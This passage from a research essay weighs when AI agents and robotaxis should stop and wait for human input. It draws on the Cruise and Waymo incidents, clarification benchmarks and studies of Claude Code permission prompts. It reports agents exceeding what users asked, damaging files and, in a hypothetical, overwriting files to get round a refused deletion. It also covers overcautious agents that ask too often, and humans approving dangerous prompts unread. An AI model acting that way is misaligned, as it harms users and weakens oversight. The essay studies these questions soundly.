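The manoeuvre was itself a safety measure, meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. Leaving the traffic lane could be sensible after a minor side impact, but the car had misclassified the collision, and it waited only about a twentieth of a second before acting on that mistake. It might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet if it hadn't detected a problem with its own motion, and it stopped without ever recognising that she was there.

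Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a brief wait for remote help is justified after a collision. Here the wait would have needed to last only a few seconds. According to the investigators' report released by Cruise (2024), one of the remote staff saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and could hear the bumps. Their answer might still have been wrong, because the remote staff later described the crash as a minor collision. But the car didn't need a correct answer from them to stay still. When emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash, they asked for the car to stay where it was until they had freed the pedestrian.

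Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as a tendency to pull over after some collisions when the car should have stayed still.

Koopman also suggests that engineers might have designed a car to move so soon because Cruise's cars had already drawn heavy criticism for stopping and blocking streets. He presents this only as a possible motive. Stranded cars annoy many people every week, so engineers would feel more pressure to prevent them than to plan for the extremely rare case of a pedestrian trapped under a car.

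### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation before going. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that the car then waits until someone responds, which usually happens promptly.

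For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual number, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was far smaller, and had not yet adapted them to the larger fleet.

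Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they seem to have counted stops as cars.

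The city's account describes the effects on emergency services and public transit. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a stationary one delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also doesn't establish that the car that delayed the ambulance was waiting for confirmation.

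Each car's decision to wait was reasonable by itself, but hundreds of cars depended on the same small group of people. Waymo (2026) said on its blog in February that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose that each assistant needs 30 seconds per request, an invented figure. Together they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 130 arrive every minute, a car typically waits a few seconds. If requests rise by about 15%, to 150 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, a new request has 300 others ahead of it, and the car obstructs traffic for more than two minutes before an assistant reaches its request.

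Stopped cars can also prolong one another's delays. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. A system that treats each car as independent may handle that badly. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

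Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so the cars have enough context to ask less often. That should reduce the backlog, though people will also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. A rule to stay still when unsure would have helped the woman under the Cruise car, but Waymo's cars were already following such a rule when they blocked the intersections.

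### How much the answers help

Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings a useful answer. Several experiments have measured how much agents gain from asking about vague tasks, but the questions were about missing requirements, such as which file format the user wants, rather than how much risk she accepts. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the server case.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that receiving the information they requested would raise agents' success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was underspecified and by 8.1 points when the context was. But the agents rarely asked. Their average request rate was between 8.5% and 10.7% in every harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) except NullClaw, where it was 26.6%. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks by changing only the harness.

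Agents also often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who left some requirements unstated. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. If every question makes the agent wait and only 24% of them address a missing requirement, asking is worthwhile on average only if the benefit of learning a missing requirement is more than four times the harm of one wait.

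The same agents often failed to ask when they should have. Most of the omissions were in tasks that called for information, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked in more than 5% of those cases. When agents did ask about the missing requirement, they eventually met it in 10 of 33 cases on these tasks and in 14 of 20 on tasks that called for an action. The failures were partly due to the simulated users, since 9% of their answers conflicted with the task. Agents also asked more often on harder tasks, so the low success rate doesn't mean that asking made things worse.

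In programming, the gains from asking questions can be small. In *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing questions whose answers would change the program raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 62.5% to 64.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.1% to 57.3%. Another questioning method, ClarifyGPT, lowered Gemini's to 53.4%. Agents also misjudge how much to ask. *LHAW* (2026) found that, in trials where agents asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38%, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%.

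A gain of two percentage points would justify waiting a few seconds but probably not losing a night. On the server, a reply is much more valuable because the owner may know at once whether the directory matters. An agent therefore shouldn't stop for every open question, especially if asking needlessly leads its principal to approve requests without reading them.

### When waiting is cheap

Waiting does little harm when nothing gets worse in the meantime. Suppose the agent can only delete the directory or wait, and the meeting is at 5 p.m. instead of 9 a.m. If there is a 95% chance that the owner reads the message after breakfast and solves the problem in time, waiting is worth 95, compared with 70 for deletion. The cautious, risk-neutral and bold owners described earlier would all want the agent to wait, so it wouldn't need to know which kind of owner it had.

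An agent can also choose a better place to stop. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, where they would obstruct traffic less than in a lane. Similarly, an agent converting a company's customer records to a new format should ask its questions before it changes the first record, because pausing halfway would leave staff with records in two incompatible formats.

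A question the owner could answer in ten seconds at her desk can hold up the work for eight hours once she has gone to bed. For planned work, the agent can read the whole task and ask what it needs to know before she leaves. That would have spared the Claude Code user who came back to an unanswered question the delay, if the agent could have foreseen the question. Asking ahead wouldn't have helped with the server, which failed while its owner was asleep.

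If the agent has other work to do, an unanswered question delays only the work that depends on the answer. Claude Code's option to refuse an unapproved action and continue relies on this. But the agent has to treat the refusal as applying to the result, not just the command. If it can't get permission to delete the archive directory and overwrites the files with empty ones instead, the owner still loses her archive.

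Finally, few agents should be waiting for the same person. Suppose one fault brings down 30 servers overnight, all the owners are asleep, and a colleague on call can deal with five requests in time. Each agent has about a 17% chance of a reply, and messaging while moving is worth 70.8, slightly more than deletion. With 40 servers, the chance falls to 12.5% and the same plan is worth 69.4, slightly less than deletion. An agent can't tell from its own task how many others are waiting, so it might still assume a 30% chance. Someone who can see all the requests could group them, and if one backup covers every directory, the colleague could settle all 40 with one answer.

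## Whether people switch off or work around cautious agents

Suppose a server's owner approved dozens of an agent's requests to clear temporary files every day last month, then told it to stop asking. When the disk fills up overnight, the agent deletes an old directory without asking her. The requests were meant to protect her files, but there were so many that she turned them off and lost the chance to review the only deletion that mattered.

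People bypass a cautious agent when they switch off its checks, approve its requests without reading them, or move to a less cautious agent. If interrupting people too often leads to enough bypassing, a stricter default could cause more harm than a milder one.

### When stricter checks do more harm

The numbers in this example are invented. Without any checks, 3% of an agent's risky tasks end in harm. Strict checks cut that to 0.5% and lighter checks cut it to 1%. If 5% of users switch the lighter checks off, the average rate of harm is

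0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 3% = 1.1%

If a share *b* of users switch the strict checks off, the average is

(1 − *b*) × 0.5% + *b* × 3% = 0.5% + *b* × 2.5%

which is more than 1.1% once *b* exceeds 24%.

This assumes that people who switch the checks off do nothing else to protect themselves. If they watch the agent closely enough to halve the harm to 1.5%, average harm under the lighter checks is 1.025%, and the strict checks do worse only if more than 52.5% of users switch them off.

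The calculation also assumes that everyone who keeps the checks on reads the requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until she catches only 20% of the dangerous ones. When the agent asked about all 125 possible actions, many of them hard to judge, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about 64% of the actions, the best rate for this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, so it can't show whether real people do.

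### What Claude Code's users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of real-world interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but only see individual actions by the other agents. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

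Claude Code then asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

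Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. But 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting, so most of its questions would remain even if it never asked for permission.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by the other companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 actions. Waghmare and Sufi labelled as irreversible more than half of the tools that change something, so agents may rarely use those tools, or Claude may have applied a looser standard.

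Interruptions may not be the reason automatic approval rose. People may have come to trust Claude, or they may have changed a default that never suited them, as Anthropic suggests. The figures also leave out people who stopped using Claude Code before 750 sessions, some of whom may have moved to a less cautious agent.

### Careless users or watchful ones

Anthropic thinks experienced users are moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes from these data that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. A survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this reading. About 69% said they step in while an agent is working, and 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write,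 delete or gain extra privileges.

But the same survey is also evidence that people grow careless. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, and people probably overstate how careful they are. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

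*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people's reviews of code that AI agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers stopped looking closely, the code improved, or the reviewers learned which faults matter.

The reasons people interrupt Claude are more informative than how often they do. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically to stop a dangerous action, although some corrections may have done so. The interruptions are therefore good evidence that experienced users pay attention to the work, but weaker evidence that those users prevent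 harm.

Watching also works better for some mistakes than others. A user who sees an agent start to rewrite the wrong part of a program can stop it and lose only a few minutes' work. If the agent deletes a directory, the files may be gone before she has read the command. The server's owner can't watch while she is asleep. If, with experience, she has come to approve everything automatically, she won't get a question or see a reason to intervene.

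### How carefully people read permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that people approve without reading, because someone who read every prompt would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they do consider some requests. But a user may reject a harmless plan because she prefers another approach.

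A better test is whether people notice a prompt that they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour was being measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

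The fall from 17% to 5% may mean that repeated prompts wear down people's attention, but it could also arise if the testers who reached 50 prompts had been the fastest approvers all along. About 83% approved the dangerous command even near the start, so tiredness explains only a small part of the failure. Turan's simulation used a perfect reviewer for the first 25 requests, which looks far too optimistic. But the testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were not working on their own projects.

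If people caught only 13.6% of harmful actions in the invented example, asking about everything would reduce harm from 3% to about 2.6%, even if nobody switched the prompts off. The lighter checks would reduce it to 1.1%. People approving prompts without reading them could therefore weaken a strict default more than people switching it off.

Auto mode is Anthropic's response to this problem. A separate model reviews actions that could do damage and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the testers' study.

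Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work, because users chose their mode and Anthropic advises them to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its new default is safe.

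Anthropic's earlier results were less favourable. The reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude without checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully reviewed every action.

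Many people are in the first group. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts off, though heavy users start more sessions than others do, so the share of people may differ. The 25% happens to be close to the 24% at which strict checks begin to do worse in the example, but the example's rates of harm are invented.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had approved actions automatically. This doesn't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because the reports don't include sessions where nothing went wrong. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the user faced a prompt that didn't make the effects clear. For instance, a prompt to run a program by name doesn't show what the program will do to the user's files.

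### An experiment with fewer prompts

If frequent prompts make people careless, people who get fewer prompts should answer them better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence on this from an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as publicly announcing that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for.

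One group had to approve every action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the person. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
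| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two groups, because Yan assigned people to them at random and everyone in both had to decide on all seven unrequested actions. The group with 18 prompts approved slightly fewer of these actions than the group with 10, so I see no sign that the extra prompts made people less careful. But the study took about 11 minutes on average, which may be too short for people to tire of the questions.

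The third group's approval rate is harder to interpret because people saw a prompt only when they had chosen "ask". Choosing "never" blocked the action without a prompt, so the 66.8% leaves out some of the most cautious decisions. People in this group could easily have avoided prompts, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. They chose before answering any prompts, though, and might have chosen differently after a month of them.

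### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a clinician prescribes a drug, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another medicine. The clinician can usually override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

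Researchers in this field also check whether overrides were justified, which approval rates for AI agents don't measure. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies in the review. Clinicians most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. These can be good reasons to continue, and the software often lacks the information to consider them.

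Clinicians are right to override many alerts. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, only 5.8% of 1,799 alerts were both correct and relevant to the patient. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that 7.3% of 382 cases were clinically relevant, although the researchers chose drugs because clinicians often overrode their alerts. A clinician who overrides more than 90% of such alerts may be judging them well.

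Other overrides look careless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covered 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians overrode 95% of them, and the records gave no reason for 37.7%. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

Clinicians who see more alerts tend to override a larger share. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers with more than 20 kidney-related alerts overrode 90.5%, while those with 20 or fewer overrode 70%. The first group may have grown tired of the alerts, but they may also have had patients whose kidney problems they already knew about. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, so unnecessary alerts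 can't explain most of them.

Removing unimportant alerts doesn't by itself make clinicians follow the rest. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where screening had already kept unimportant drug-interaction alerts to a minimum. Clinicians still accepted only 40% of the alerts they received. Reviewers judged about 68% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, but the sample came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent the others.

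Grading alerts by severity has had mixed results. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings where the software graded alerts and 34% where it didn't. Better attention may not explain the whole difference, because software that blocked overrides of those warnings would also produce a rate of 100%. In another hospital, clinicians overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software had graded "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Many of those alerts were false alarms, partly because the software didn't account for details about the patient.

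Alerts can be useful even when people override most of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites evidence linking decision-support systems to up to 81% fewer medication errors, even though override rates can exceed 90%. So a 97% approval rate for an agent's requests is not by itself a reason to abolish the requests. However, a doctor often has more information about the patient than the software has, while a user who sees a long command may know less about its effects than the agent that wrote it. Her approval is then weaker evidence of safety than a doctor's override.

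### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies measures how interruptions affect both whether people bypass an agent and how much harm results. Yan's participants couldn't switch to another agent or tire of interruptions over several months. Anthropic followed users for longer but didn't assign them different numbers of prompts. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a schedule for confirming steps during a task, but its user study compared that schedule only with confirming everything at the end.

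A better study would randomly assign new users to agents that ask before every change, before changes that are hard to reverse, or only before irreversible ones. Users could change the setting, and researchers would record over several months who switched the prompts off, who left for another product, and how much harm occurred. An occasional fake request for something dangerous, like the one in Anthropic's study, would show whether people were still reading the prompts.

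Researchers would need to count harm among everyone assigned to each agent, including those who removed its checks. If they counted only people who kept the checks on, the strictest agent could look safest because its least patient users would be left out.

The study would have to be large. In the invented example, if 40% of users switched off the strict checks, harm would average 1.5% instead of the 1.1% under the lighter ones. Researchers would need about 12,600 risky tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if the same users contributed many tasks. A company with a popular agent could collect that many, but few independent researchers could.

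### A laxer default or better-chosen questions

Even if strict checks lead some users to switch them off or work around them, that alone doesn't justify giving everyone lighter ones. Suppose 30% of users would switch strict checks off. The average risk of harm would be 1.25% with strict checks and 1.1% with lighter ones. But lighter checks would raise the risk from 0.5% to at least 1% for the careful 70% who would have kept the strict checks on, because other users are impatient.

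A developer could instead offer the lighter checks only to people who are about to remove the strict ones. If all of the impatient 30% accepted and kept the lighter checks on, average harm would be

0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 1% = 0.65%

and nobody who preferred the strict checks would lose them. Auto mode began in much this way, as an alternative for people who would otherwise run Claude without checks, before Anthropic made it the default. That later change is easier to defend if the reviewing model really does catch far more than ordinary users, as Anthropic's test suggests, but the careful minority should still be able to review actions themselves.

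Agents can also interrupt people less without letting more harm through. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes can do only limited damage. An agent can also explain what a command will do when it asks for approval, and group related requests into one question. If changes like these kept the harm at 0.5% and only 5% of users switched the checks off, the average would be 0.625%.

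But the agent has to choose the right questions, and agents often misjudge which actions are dangerous or permitted. People may also say yes to a well-chosen question without reading it, as most testers did even early in their sessions. For losses that can't be undone, backups and limits built into the software are safer, because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

The risk that people will bypass a cautious agent is mainly a reason for it not to ask too often, and an agent can be cautious without asking. Moving the server's directory interrupts nobody, so the owner has no prompt to ignore or switch off. But over many such nights, her server would be down at nine about 35% of the time, and she might replace the agent with one that deletes old directories. The studies of permission prompts don't measure how often people abandon a cautious agent because it fails to finish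 the job.
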